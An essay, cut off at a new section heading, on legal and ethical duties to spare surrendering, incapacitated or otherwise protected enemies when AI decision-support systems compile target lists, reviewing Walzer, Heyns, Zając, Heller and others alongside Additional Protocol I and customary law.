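# Mercy, Surrender and the Capacity to Hold Fire When Strikes Are Approved from Machine-Made Lists

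## Surrender, incapacity, mercy and how strikes are approved from a list

List-based strike approval is a military procedure in which people appear as targets in a list or queue and a human reviewer approves or rejects each entry. Software now helps compile these lists. Such software is called a decision-support system because it finds, ranks or recommends targets, while a human still gives the order to strike. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

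Most of the legal and ethical debate has concerned autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that decision-support systems have had comparatively little attention. One argument from the older debate holds that killing an enemy respects his dignity only if someone can notice that he is surrendering, or is helpless, or that there is some other reason to spare him, and can then hold fire. This capacity to refrain exists if a person somewhere in the chain of decision can stop the attack, for legal or other reasons, before the weapon takes effect. An autonomous weapon that nobody is watching seems to remove it. The case is harder to judge when a human approves strikes from a list, because a person is involved but may be reading a file in an office days before the strike.

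### Duties to spare and the choice to spare

An attacker must hold fire when an enemy has surrendered or is incapacitated. Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This covers a person who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of unconsciousness, wounds or sickness. He keeps the protection only while he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Henckaerts (2005), in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, lists almost the same rule as customary law, which binds warring parties even without a treaty. His version adds shipwreck to the causes of helplessness and applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

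Surrender has to be communicated to someone, and it takes effect before capture. Michael Cottier, in a commentary that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, explains that soldiers who lay down their arms become prisoners of war only when they come into the enemy's power, and that the ban on attacking them covers the time in between. That time may be a minute if infantry are fifty metres away, but it may have no obvious end if there is an aircraft overhead and no troops in the district.

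An incapacitated enemy is protected even if he cannot signal. A man unconscious from loss of blood has the same protection as one who waves a white cloth, but someone has to notice his condition or be told of it. Sparing either kind of enemy is traditionally called giving quarter. Article 40 of the Protocol forbids anyone to order that there be no survivors, to threaten an adversary with such an order or to fight on that basis.

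Mercy, unlike these duties, is a choice to spare an enemy whom the law permits one to kill. On Henckaerts's list, every member of a state's armed forces in an international war is a combatant, except medical and religious personnel, so an army cook is as lawful a target as a machine-gunner. A sniper who has the cook in his sights and lets him go has done something the law of war neither required nor forbade, though he may have to answer to his superiors. Maya Brehm's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for the British campaign organisation Article 36, notes that those who decide on an attack may also decline it, even when the person fits the description of a valid target.

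Lawyers disagree about when sparing an enemy is a duty and when it is a choice. Brehm records a continuing controversy, known as "kill or capture", over whether an attacker may kill a member of the enemy's armed forces at any time so long as that person is not out of the fight. If the lawyers who doubt this are right, the law requires some acts that look like mercy.

The duties to spare enemies who surrender or are incapacitated depend on a few kinds of fact. A procedure must let people in the chain establish those facts, and a commander can instruct all of them to stop when they do. Mercy does not depend on a fixed set of facts. One person holds fire because the enemy is very young, another because he has just seen the enemy hanging out washing, and a third is unmoved by either. No enemy can claim mercy as a right. It requires somebody who sees enough of the target to be moved and has permission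 to let a lawful target go. A procedure could in principle honour every surrender and every disabling wound and still leave no room for mercy.

### Six stages from data to impact

American doctrine describes publicly and in detail how a military staff builds a target list and acts on it. The main text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), covers fuel depots as much as people, but the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* expressly lists individuals among possible targets. In outline, a strike on a listed person runs through data collection, nomination, human review, tracking, weapon release and impact, though other forces may divide the work differently.

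Intelligence staff collect data from satellite images, phones and informants. The resulting reports cover a great many people, most of whom nobody has yet singled out.

At nomination, an analyst or a program picks one person out of this material and proposes him as a target. In the American procedure, staff then open an electronic folder under an identification code and move the entry to a list of candidates once their analysis meets a set standard. A program looks for people who match attributes that somebody chose beforehand. Journalists' sources describe Israeli systems in Gaza this way and claim that reviewers rubber-stamped the results. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) contrasts their claim with the Israeli military's reply that a machine's recommendation does not confirm anyone as a militant.

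Human review may involve one officer or several. Under the Joint Chiefs' scheme, a board or similar body checks that each candidate meets the commander's criteria and that striking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the force's own instructions on when it may fire. Military lawyers advise. The commander then approves a list in order of priority. He can first ask intelligence agencies to vet a doubtful entry, but the Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because the agencies could not keep up. They also caution commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective, which gives reviewers a reason to hesitate before refusing an entry. If a program produced the entry, reviewers also risk automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

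Staff cannot carry out a strike on an approved entry until they know where the person is. In the tracking stage, intelligence and operations staff, who need not include the reviewer, find him, fix his position and follow his movements. If they lose him, they have to fix his position again and may have to repeat the search. The US Air Force distinguishes deliberate targeting, where there is time to put a target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where staff identify the target too late to include it in the plan. A strike on a listed person at home can have elements of both, with an early, unhurried decision that he is a target and a later, hurried decision to strike him that night.

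After approval, a pilot, drone crew or gun crew receives the order and releases the weapon. On paper, the strike can still be stopped at this stage. For planned targets, the Joint Chiefs want staff to confirm the earlier decisions at the point of execution and change or cancel them where necessary. They also want identification of the target to continue throughout the engagement. These are real safeguards, and they mean that approval is not the last human decision. But they apply to radars and bridges as well as people, and identification can rest on electronic means as well as sight, so a crew can be sure it has the right man without knowing whether he is incapacitated or trying to surrender.

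Nobody acts at the moment of impact. After a weapon is released, a person can intervene before impact only if the weapon still accepts commands and someone is watching who has a reason to send one.

A soldier facing an enemy sees him, decides whether to fire, and can look again before pulling the trigger, all within seconds. An enemy who wants to surrender knows whom to address. Approving strikes from a list spreads the observing, deciding and checking across several people and several days, and the person with the authority to refuse a strike may never see the target.

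With an autonomous weapon, as Brehm describes it, the planners do not set the time and place of each use of force. Sensors gather data, algorithms compare the data with a stored profile of a target, and the weapon fires without any human having evaluated what the sensors picked up. According to the Red Cross's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a misidentification by an autonomous weapon harms people directly, while with decision support the risk of harm is indirect. A human decision still lies between the error and the victim when strikes are approved from a list, which is the best reason to think a list is safer. But an autonomous weapon's sensors are trained on the target when it attacks, while the person reviewing a list relies on evidence as old as the file.

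One strike can also combine AI that nominates targets with AI in the weapon itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats these two uses separately, but it also discusses "last mile targeting", the use of AI in weapons that have only limited autonomy or that lose their link to a human operator. A machine then finishes an attack on a person whom a human approved as a target. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two technologies for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, and the institute's summary emphasizes the phases of the targeting cycle in which forces use each of them.

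### A man nominated on Monday

In an invented case, a program nominates a man on Monday as a fighter in an armed group. On Tuesday a reviewer reads his file and approves the entry. On Thursday night a tracker locates him at home, and an hour later a bomb hits the house. The file is correct on Monday, when the man has a continuous combat role in the group, which is what makes a member of a non-state force a lawful target, according to Brehm's summary of the law.

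Suppose instead that he deserted on Wednesday. He has not surrendered, since he has told the enemy nothing and is not in its hands. But if he has left for good, he no longer has the role that made him a target, and he is a civilian again. Henckaerts's rules require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. So there may well be a duty to spare him, though it comes from his civilian status and not from being out of the fight. If he had deserted from a state's army and the law still counted him as one of its soldiers, sparing him might have been an act of mercy. In either case, someone would have to know that he had left and did not intend to return.

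Or suppose that he never deserted and is lying in bed with a stomach wound. What matters then is whether he can defend himself, and knowing that he is hurt doesn't settle that, because a man with a bandaged hand can still fight. His wife knows how bad the wound is, and so does the doctor, if there was one. The people who could call off the strike would need that knowledge, or a clear enough view of him to judge for themselves, before the bomb lands.

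| Stage | When | Who acts | What would reveal the desertion | What would reveal the wound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Before Monday, perhaps continuing | Intelligence staff | A report from Wednesday or later that he has left | A report of the injury and its severity |
| Nomination | Monday | The program or an analyst | Nothing: he has not left yet | Earlier reports, if he was already hurt |
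| Human review | Tuesday | The reviewer | Nothing: he has not left yet | The file, if he was already hurt and someone recorded it |
| Tracking | Thursday night | The tracker | News of his role as well as his whereabouts | A view of him, or word from someone in the house |
| Weapon release | Within the hour | The pilot or operator | A message from the tracker or intelligence staff | The same, or a sensor that shows his condition |
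| Impact | An hour after the tracker finds him | Nobody | Too late | Too late |

The desertion is the harder of the two cases. The reviewer who judged whether the man belonged on the list finished on Tuesday, a day before the man deserted. The people still working on Thursday have the job of finding and hitting him. An intelligence officer may even have the report of his desertion without knowing that a strike depends on it. More care from the reviewer would have made no difference unless someone had brought the entry back to him.

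Knowledge alone would not save the man either. A reviewer or pilot with the authority to say no has a formal choice, but it is effective only if he also has the information, the time and the freedom to use it. In a chain like this one, these can easily end up with different people. The tracker may have the information but no authority, while the reviewer who has the authority may already have gone home. At which of the six stages, if any, could someone see a reason to stop and act on it?

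## The argument that killing in war requires someone able to hold fire

Attackers have a legal duty to spare enemies who surrender or are incapacitated, and a good enough machine might one day comply with it without human help. Philosophers who want a human to be able to hold fire often grant this for the sake of argument. They imagine a weapon that never attacks civilians or soldiers who are surrendering or helpless, and they claim that something would still be wrong if nobody could have stopped the attack. Some say the person killed has lost a chance of mercy, while others say he has been killed by something with no right to kill him. A person who reviews a target's file from a desk may therefore satisfy one version of the argument but not another.

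### The man holding up his trousers

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories about soldiers who could lawfully have shot an enemy in their sights but did not. One enemy was taking a bath and another was smoking a cigarette. Walzer called these enemies "naked soldiers". One of the stories comes from George Orwell, who fought against Franco in the Spanish Civil War, and *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes it at length.

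Orwell saw an enemy soldier, probably taking a message to an officer, leave his trench and run along the parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed from a hundred yards, but said he held fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

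The rules of war allowed Orwell to shoot, but Walzer thought refusals like his were central to what he called the war convention, the norms by which people judge conduct in war. Walzer held that to say a man has a right to life is to recognise him as a fellow creature whose person is worth as much as one's own, and Orwell had recognised this about the man he chose not to shoot.

Orwell's decision depended on seeing the man and on being free not to fire. If he had been an artillery officer shelling the same trench from a map, he would not have known about the trousers, so they could not have changed his decision. If a superior had threatened him with a pistol, he might have seen a fellow creature and still shot him. Not all the philosophers who came after Walzer keep both conditions.

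Some of Walzer's cases are less clearly acts of mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky note that several of the naked soldiers, such as a man swimming in a river, posed no immediate threat and would have been easy to capture. Lawyers who think an attacker must capture an enemy when he safely can would call sparing the swimmer a duty. Orwell's runner is a better example of mercy because he was on his own side's parapet, a hundred yards away, where nobody could have captured him.

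### Doing better than the law requires

Christof Heyns raised a related worry in a 2013 report to the United Nations as its Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. He imagined armies replacing soldiers with machines that never fall below the standard we expect of humans but cannot rise above it either. In that case, he wrote, "we may risk giving up on hope for a better world". Heyns (2017) later described this new way of dying as "death by algorithm". He also observed that soldiers, unlike machines, sometimes see that a killing would be lawful but awful.

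His argument has four steps:

1. The law of war sets a minimum standard, and it permits some killings that are awful all the same.
2. Soldiers sometimes refrain from a killing that the law permits, because something holds them back.
3. Nothing would hold back a machine whose makers had set it to use all the force that the law allows.
4. If such machines replace soldiers, people will die whom soldiers would have spared.

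The third step depends on how the machine is instructed. Designers could tell it to spare some lawful targets, but they would have to think of the reasons for sparing people in advance, and they would be unlikely to include an exception for men whose trousers are falling down.

Someone may challenge the second step by doubting that mercy is worth its drawbacks, or that soldiers are merciful often enough for it to matter.

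### Grant at Richmond

In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) asks anyone who claims that a weapon violates human dignity to say what wrong it does and to whom. By dignity he means the inherent worth of every human being. That worth gives fighters the right not to be killed treacherously, made to suffer needlessly, or attacked once they have surrendered or become helpless. Zając finds no further right for fighters to be spared while they are still fighting.

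Heyns also objected that an autonomous weapon reduces a person to an object to be destroyed. Zając replies that soldiers attack each other as threats and seldom have the chance in combat to see the enemy as anything else. A machine has no life to protect, so it could take more risks than a soldier to capture an enemy.

Zając thinks the argument about mercy is the only argument from dignity that cannot be reduced to another concern, such as legal compliance. But he thinks mercy has a downside, which he illustrates with the Confederate evacuation of Richmond in 1865, near the end of the American Civil War. The Union general Ulysses S. Grant saw the enemy army escaping across a bridge and could have brought up artillery to fire on it, but chose not to. He explained that he "had not the heart" to fire on a mass of beaten, fleeing men, and that he hoped to capture them soon. Over the next week,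 those men fought his own in some of the most desperate combat of the war. Grant worried throughout that they would escape and become a guerrilla force. Zając says that preventing this took great effort, luck and other people's decisions.

Grant's own soldiers bore the risk of his mercy, and Zając thinks this is typical. Grant at least knew enough about the campaign to estimate the danger, and as commanding general he had the legal authority to expose his men to it. A private has neither that knowledge nor that authority, and when he lets an enemy go, his comrades may have to face that enemy again. Zając concludes that soldiers whose cause is unjust should not be fighting at all, and that when the cause is just, acts of mercy by low-ranking soldiers probably do more harm than good on average.

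Zając makes the example more one-sided than it is. Grant gave two reasons, and the hope of capturing the army was a military one, so it is unclear how much of the risk was due to mercy. An average is also a poor guide to a particular case. If a soldier can tell that one half-dressed messenger will hardly affect the battle, the average does not remove his reason to spare the man.

A senior reviewer or commander who approves strikes from a list is in some ways closer to Grant than to Orwell. He probably understands better than a private how much one enemy fighter matters to the campaign, and he may have the authority to accept the risk of leaving that fighter alive. But he is less likely to come across anything that makes him want to spare the fighter.

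### Children and forced soldiers

Zając allows exceptions. He thinks that naked soldiers deserved mercy in wars like the First World War, where both sides were in the wrong and armies punished conscripts who refused to fight. Sparing an enemy who posed no immediate threat could also lead to a tacit local truce and save lives on both sides. He accepts that even soldiers fighting a just war have some reason to spare enemy conscripts, and that this reason is stronger the more the conscripts' own side has coerced them.

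He is most troubled by child soldiers and by what he calls slave soldiers, who fight because someone has credibly threatened to kill them and their families. He takes a case from Paul Scharre, whose small unit was watching a village at the centre of Taliban activity. The enemy used a six-year-old child as a spotter. The soldiers could kill the child, or fail in their mission and risk an attack by a much stronger force. They refused to treat killing the child as an option.

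Zając does not think such cases are common enough to justify banning a whole class of weapons, especially since commanders could allow for them in the rules they give the machines. He suggests that a machine might recognise a child by height. But neither a machine nor a sniper with a good view could recognise a forced soldier by sight. Someone would have to know the man's history to know that he is fighting because his commanders have threatened his family, so a well-researched file might give a better reason for mercy than seeing him would.

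Another of Zając's observations limits how far his conclusion applies to human reviewers. He says people admire mercy in soldiers largely because soldiers who are capable of it also tend to treat civilians, prisoners and the wounded properly. He suspects that human troops who never showed mercy could not fully obey the law. Because machines lack human psychology, he thinks they could obey the law without mercy. But reviewers are human, and if Zając is right about people, reviewers who never feel inclined to spare a lawful target may also be worse at noticing an unlawful one.

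### Whether the critics idealise soldiers

The other doubt about Heyns's argument concerns how soldiers behave. Heller (2023) contends that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons rests on the idea that the weapons are unacceptable because they are not human, and he thinks the critics have too high an opinion of humans. He argues that anyone who counts the enemies soldiers spare out of compassion must also count the civilians soldiers deliberately kill because they lack it. He concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to obeying the law of war, and he lists biases that distort human judgment, including overconfidence and stereotyping.

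Heller also denies that an autonomous weapon decides to kill the way a person does. Humans program it and determine which kinds of people and objects it will attack. They cannot know each target in advance, but the same is already true of soldiers who practise reconnaissance by fire, shooting into a place where the enemy may be hiding to find out whether he is there.

The *Harvard National Security Journal* followed Heller's article with a symposium in 2025. Schwarz and Renic reply there that no critic they know of needs soldiers to be good, or even mostly good. They argue that the law of war was made with flawed human beings in mind and presupposes that whoever kills has some understanding of what killing is. A soldier who shoots into a hedge has that understanding even if he cannot see who is behind it, but a machine does not. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with ideal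 machines. The two figures he cites for machine recognition, both close to 95 per cent, come from companies' own publicity, and one is for a product meant to detect concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Heller closed the symposium with a rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), whose title suggests that he did not withdraw his charge against the critics.

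For Schwarz and Renic, it matters only that the killer understands what he is doing, so they can defend their position however badly soldiers behave and however rarely they hold fire. Heyns cannot use the same defence for his fourth step, which is that soldiers spare people whom machines would kill. That claim depends heavily on the numbers, so Heller is entitled to ask how many people soldiers kill whom machines would spare.

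Some human involvement does not reassure Schwarz and Renic. They cite a Bloomberg report that a person using Project Maven, an American program that nominates targets, could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They call this task mechanised, even though the person signing knows what a violent death is, just as the soldier at the hedge does. They evidently want the human in the chain to have more than a general understanding of death.

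### The ability not to shoot

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, tries to explain why holding fire is valuable without claiming that the enemy has a right to it. His version, the Argument from Human Agency, begins with the fact that soldiers have often not engaged the enemy even when ordered to.

Killing an enemy fighter in war is usually permissible, but it may not be desirable. Pity, empathy or mercy may move a soldier to hold fire, and he may be right to do so. He has that choice as long as he is the one firing. Once an autonomous weapon has picked a target, it carries out its programming, and nobody can revise the decision to kill. Replacing the soldier with the weapon therefore involves a moral loss, even though the enemy had no claim to be spared.

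Leveringhaus does not base this argument on dignity, and he doubts that dignity could support it. A soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions does not choose which of the men there will die, and often nobody ever knows why a particular man was killed. If this does not violate the dead man's dignity, Leveringhaus does not see why a machine would violate a fighter's dignity by selecting him over another.

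Leveringhaus questions whether the difference is that the mortar operator appreciates the value of life. In NATO's air war over Kosovo, pilots received coordinates, released their bombs from 15,000 feet and returned to base without seeing their targets. He finds it hard to believe that the value of human life was at the front of their minds.

He accepts that other considerations can outweigh his argument, since it makes no claim about the enemy's rights. If autonomous weapons greatly reduced casualties, that might justify giving up the ability to hold fire, though he puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. His argument therefore avoids Heller's most serious complaint about objections of principle, which is that they would forbid autonomous weapons even if the weapons saved civilian lives.

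Leveringhaus recognises that the Kosovo pilots are a problem for his argument. If bombing from altitude already makes it difficult to revise a decision to kill, then insisting on a human at the controls may be "too little too late". He replies that the pilot still has to decide whether to push the button, whereas nobody has anything left to decide once an autonomous weapon is on its way. He says much the same about weapons that an operator can override, but admits that the operator's real chance of doing so may be tiny. If so, he concedes, there is less reason to think autonomous weapons unique, and many weapons that armies already use are more troubling than people commonly assume.

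That concession makes the ability to hold fire a matter of degree. A sniper who watches a man for ten minutes has more chance to change his mind than a pilot given a set of coordinates, and the pilot has more than an operator with one second to press an override.

People who act late also matter more in Leveringhaus's argument, because he wants to protect the chance to revise a decision to kill at the point where someone delivers the force. A reviewer who approves an entry on Tuesday helps to make that decision, but he cannot revise it unless the entry comes back to him. If the strike happens on Thursday night, the pilot matters most on this argument, and he may know no more about the target than the pilots over Kosovo did.

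### Whom soldiers allow to kill them

Leveringhaus assumes that soldiers may kill each other. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask why they may. They start from the traditional doctrine of the moral equality of combatants, which holds that soldiers on both sides may fight within the rules of war, regardless of which side is in the right.

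They explain the doctrine by comparing soldiers with police. People have a duty to support institutions that protect others, which includes giving up certain claims against the officials who run them. A police officer who makes a proper arrest therefore doesn't wrong the suspect. The duty extends to foreign institutions, including foreign armies. By enlisting, soldiers on each side cede to enemy soldiers their right not to be attacked. The contract is a model of what the role of soldier involves, and nobody actually signs one.

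From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Attacking a soldier wrongs him unless he has ceded to his attacker the right not to be attacked.
2. He can cede that right only to someone who can bear duties in return.
3. Bearing duties requires an appreciation of the value of human life, which people get from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die.
4. An autonomous weapon has no such appreciation, however well it follows the rules.
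5. An officer cannot pass on his permission to kill to something that could not have received it from the enemy directly.
6. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill enemy soldiers therefore wrongs them, even if it attacks only soldiers who are still fighting.

The fifth step is the least obvious, and Skerker and colleagues defend it with examples from civilian life. A client lets her accountant see her financial papers, but this does not entitle the accountant to send them to another firm. A business executive cannot hand his part in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

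Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine could follow moral rules better than soldiers do merely because it makes fewer factual mistakes and reacts faster. It would then choose whom to attack without understanding why anyone's death matters. This answers one possible objection, that an autonomous weapon is either too simple to be more than a tool, in which case the officer does the killing himself, or so good at moral rules that it must be a moral agent, in which case soldiers could cede their rights to it. They accept the first half but reject the second.

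Zając criticises an earlier article by Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser for objecting that machines cannot act for the right reasons. He points out that many soldiers in just wars enlisted for adventure, a livelihood or comradeship, and would fail the same test. The version Purves and Jenkins wrote with Skerker requires only that a soldier have the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the soldier exercises it. This version also withstands Heller's catalogue of human failings, because an ordinary soldier who behaves badly still has that capacity.

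The argument does not require the person who makes the targeting decision to see the targets. Skerker and colleagues consider a missile officer on a submarine, who may be very far from the people he kills. He meets their requirement because he makes the targeting decision and can grapple with its weight. He has to know that his targets are human beings whose lives are as valuable as his own, but he does not need to know the details of those lives.

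A reviewer with a list could qualify in the same way, so long as the decision is really his. It may not be if a program picked the target and he approved the entry without reading it. The accountant's client would likewise have reason to complain if another firm had prepared her accounts and her own accountant had signed them unread. Applying the argument to lists would require saying how much of the work a person must do before a decision counts as his.

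There is also some doubt about whom the contract covers. Skerker and colleagues describe it as a contract between volunteer soldiers of states that are basically just. They set aside the harder case of conscripts, and they include insurgents only if they wear uniforms, carry their arms openly and obey the laws of war. A man whom a program has nominated as a member of an armed group may not meet those conditions, and it is then unclear whether the contract protects him. Even for soldiers, Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether such objections outweigh the good that autonomous weapons might do.

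### A law that permits and never commands

Shany and Shereshevsky also accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might obey the law better than soldiers. Their argument starts from the fact that the law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but never obliges them to. The soldier and his superiors decide whether to attack. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds acts as if the law required every such attack. An army that relied on such weapons could always be using all the force the law allows against everyone it may lawfully attack.

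Shany and Shereshevsky add an argument about dignity. People need to feel that their lives do not follow a script, especially in matters of life and death. As long as a human being can say no, the attacking soldier keeps some control over what he does, and the soldier under attack can hope that his fate is not already decided. The human may refuse out of compassion, on moral grounds or on a whim. Because the argument does not depend on the reason for refusing, it avoids the objection that human feelings include cruelty as well as pity.

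The law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, but this does not by itself show who must have the choice, or when. An officer who orders a private to fire on a lawful target has exercised the choice, and the private may face punishment if he refuses. A general who decides where to send an autonomous weapon, and against what kind of target, has exercised it too. To rule the weapon out, Shany and Shereshevsky need the further claim that somebody must still be able to choose while the attack is under way. They build this into their definition of "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about these weapons, which requires that a human operator be able to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement and does not count anything people did beforehand.

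Zając also explicitly rejects Shany and Shereshevsky's idea of dignity, which they connect with autonomy, the power to shape one's own life. Zając cannot see how anyone who accepts war at all could claim to respect the autonomy of an enemy he is trying to kill. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that they ask only that someone still be able to change the outcome. This is a modest demand, and it may not be worth much to the target.

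A weapon that spared one lawful target in a hundred at random would leave the outcome open, and a man in its sights could hope, but it would be odd to say that the lottery respected his dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky discuss a related case, a machine that imitates human restraint. They think it would weaken their argument from the permissive form of the law. They are less sure how it would affect their argument from choice, since the restraint would also be programmed.

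So the outcome has to be open because a person can choose. But if that person refuses on a whim, the target is no better off than with the lottery. The person seems to matter because he *could* have responded to something about the target, as Orwell did, and this brings back the kind of reason Shany and Shereshevsky wanted to leave open.

Like Leveringhaus, they accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument. They also doubt that the argument applies directly to decision-support systems, since a human can still refuse what the machine recommends.

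### Seeing and refusing

Zając argues well against the claim that fighters have a right to mercy, but most of the argument for a human who can hold fire does not depend on that claim. Leveringhaus disavows it. Shany and Shereshevsky argue for preserving the soldier's choice, whatever the soldier decides. Skerker and colleagues defend a right not to be attacked by the wrong kind of thing, which a soldier who kills without mercy does not violate. Heller's doubts about human behaviour weaken Heyns's argument, which depends on soldiers sparing people in practice, more than they weaken arguments that require only that a soldier be able to.

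The remaining arguments require different things of a reviewer. Mercy of the kind Orwell described requires someone who perceives the target, or at least learns something about him that could count as a reason to let him live. Heyns's argument also requires such a person, because a soldier who knows nothing about a man has little to hold him back. Skerker and colleagues require only that a human who understands what killing is makes the decision. Shany and Shereshevsky require only that a human could say no, although their definition of control requires him to be present during the attack.

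It is harder to say how Leveringhaus's argument applies to a pilot who has nothing but coordinates. The pilot can refuse to push the button, so he has the ability that Leveringhaus wants to preserve. But Leveringhaus values that ability because it lets people act on pity, empathy and mercy. The pilot might refuse because he is sick of the war or no longer trusts the people who send him coordinates. He knows nothing about the man in the house, so nothing about that man can be his reason for refusing.

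In the invented case of the man nominated on Monday, the reviewer who reads the file on Tuesday meets the condition that Skerker and colleagues set, if he really makes the decision. But he acts too early to meet the conditions set by Leveringhaus and by Shany and Shereshevsky, which could be met only by someone who can still call off the bomb on Thursday night. The reviewer and the pilot may never see the man. The tracker might, if he has a camera on the house, and he could notice something like a pair of falling trousers. That could save the man only if the tracker were able to stop the strike himself or reach someone who could.

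## What the law requires an attacker to notice

An attacker must hold fire if the target is a civilian, has surrendered or is incapacitated, but the law does not oblige him to spare a man because his trousers are falling down. He breaks the law if he attacks someone he knew, or should have known, was in one of those three groups. The main rules on what he should have known date from 1977, long before any army compiled target lists with software.

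### Three articles, from the order to the strike

Article 40 of *Additional Protocol I*, which prohibits denying quarter, applies earliest, because a commander can break it with an order or a threat before anyone fires. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck list the same prohibition as Rule 46 in their study of customary law for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They found that states accept it in civil wars as well as wars between states.

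A target list is not an order to give no quarter merely because it names people to kill. The staff who keep it may intend to hold fire if a listed man puts up his hands. They would break Article 40 if approval meant he had to be killed whatever happened afterwards, for example if crews had a standing instruction to strike again at any listed man who survived the first bomb, regardless of his condition.

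Article 41 and its customary counterpart, Rule 47, apply next. They protect a person who is out of the fight, but only from being the target. Buchan (2018) points out in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* that an attack on another target may still lawfully kill someone who has surrendered, so long as the incidental harm is not excessive. A badly wounded fighter is in much the same position if the attack is aimed at two healthy fighters planning an ambush in the next room.

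Article 57 sets out the duties to verify a target and to cancel or suspend a mistaken attack, and it applies from planning to impact. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian and that the Protocol does not otherwise forbid the attack. Because Article 41 is one of the Protocol's prohibitions, planners must do more than establish that a man belongs to the enemy's forces. Rules 16 and 19 are the customary law versions of the duties to verify and to cancel or suspend. Brehm's note for the campaign group Article 36 adds that an attacker must be able to assess the expected harm to civilians and call off an attack that would cause too much of it. A process in which nobody could stop a strike after its approval would fail that requirement.

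The law requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions, which a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Conventional Weapons defines as those that are practicable in all the circumstances, including military ones. Attackers therefore do not have to be certain, and an army does not have to lose a battle to check on one man's health.

### What an attacker should recognise

Article 41 prohibits attacking anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. A gunner who sees a man's raised hands and fires breaks the first half of the rule. The second half covers a gunner who did not realise that the man was surrendering but should have. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons published in *Texas National Security Review*, treats this as an objective standard, under which the attacker's actual belief about the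 man does not matter.

Courts and lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available to him at the time. They call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American tribunal tried at Nuremberg in the Hostages Case. In 1944 he had laid waste to part of northern Norway because he wrongly thought that Soviet troops were close behind him. The judges acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him at the time.

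*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* applies the rule to soldiers at different distances. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and look at him before firing, so the law requires him to notice that the man is helpless. The crew of a supporting helicopter know less, and a fighter pilot who strafes the trench several times can hardly tell whether his first pass wounded anyone. The law does not require the pilot to know this, so it may be lawful for him to fire on the same injured man the infantryman must spare.

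The customary rule is shorter than the treaty rule. As Buchan quotes it, Rule 47 prohibits attacks on persons "who are recognized as *hors de combat*", but does not mention people the attacker should have recognised. This could matter for the United States and Israel, which have not ratified the Protocol, because a government lawyer might argue that custom forbids only attacks on people the attacker actually recognised as helpless. That reading would protect people only when their attackers admitted what they saw, and American practice does not support it. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fitted with ploughs filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had been trying to surrender. In its official report on the incident, the United States treated the question as one of reasonableness and did not argue that only actual knowledge counted.

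### An attacker who has arranged not to look

If the law judges attackers on the information they have, they have an incentive to gather less of it. For example, the camera on a drone circling the listed man's house on Thursday night could show whether he walks to his door or has to be carried. But if the crew's orders are to report only his location, nobody recognises that he is helpless because nobody has been assigned to check.

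The force probably could not rely on that. Information is reasonably available if someone could get it by glancing at a screen. Article 57 also requires attackers to seek out information. Buchan suggests that a commander who has pinned down an enemy may have to use night-vision goggles or good binoculars, if he has them to hand, to check whether the enemy is trying to surrender. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues similarly, about tools for authenticating images, that verification is a positive duty and that what is feasible depends on the means available. In this case, the available means include a camera already over the house.

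The duty falls on whoever plans or decides on the attack, so dividing up the work does not remove it. A planner who leaves the people watching the target unable to reach the people deciding on the strike has himself failed to take a feasible precaution. If he also expects some targets to be helpless and has decided that this makes no difference, he comes close to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

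The force's legal position is much better if it has no camera over the house. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a method of attack is not illegal just because it makes an enemy's condition hard to determine. Artillery crews have long fired at men they could not see, and states do not regard this as denying quarter. The law distinguishes fairly well between a crew that cannot look and one that has chosen not to, but it deals less well with choices an army made years earlier. An army that buys thousands of bombs and very few cameras is also choosing not to look, but it would be hard to convict anyone for those purchases.

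A lack of time can also excuse an attacker. Buchan would not require the commander to fetch his binoculars if the delay would compromise the military objective. A crew with only minutes before a man drives away has some claim to this excuse, but the claim is weaker for people who approved him as a target two days before the strike.

### How a fighter surrenders

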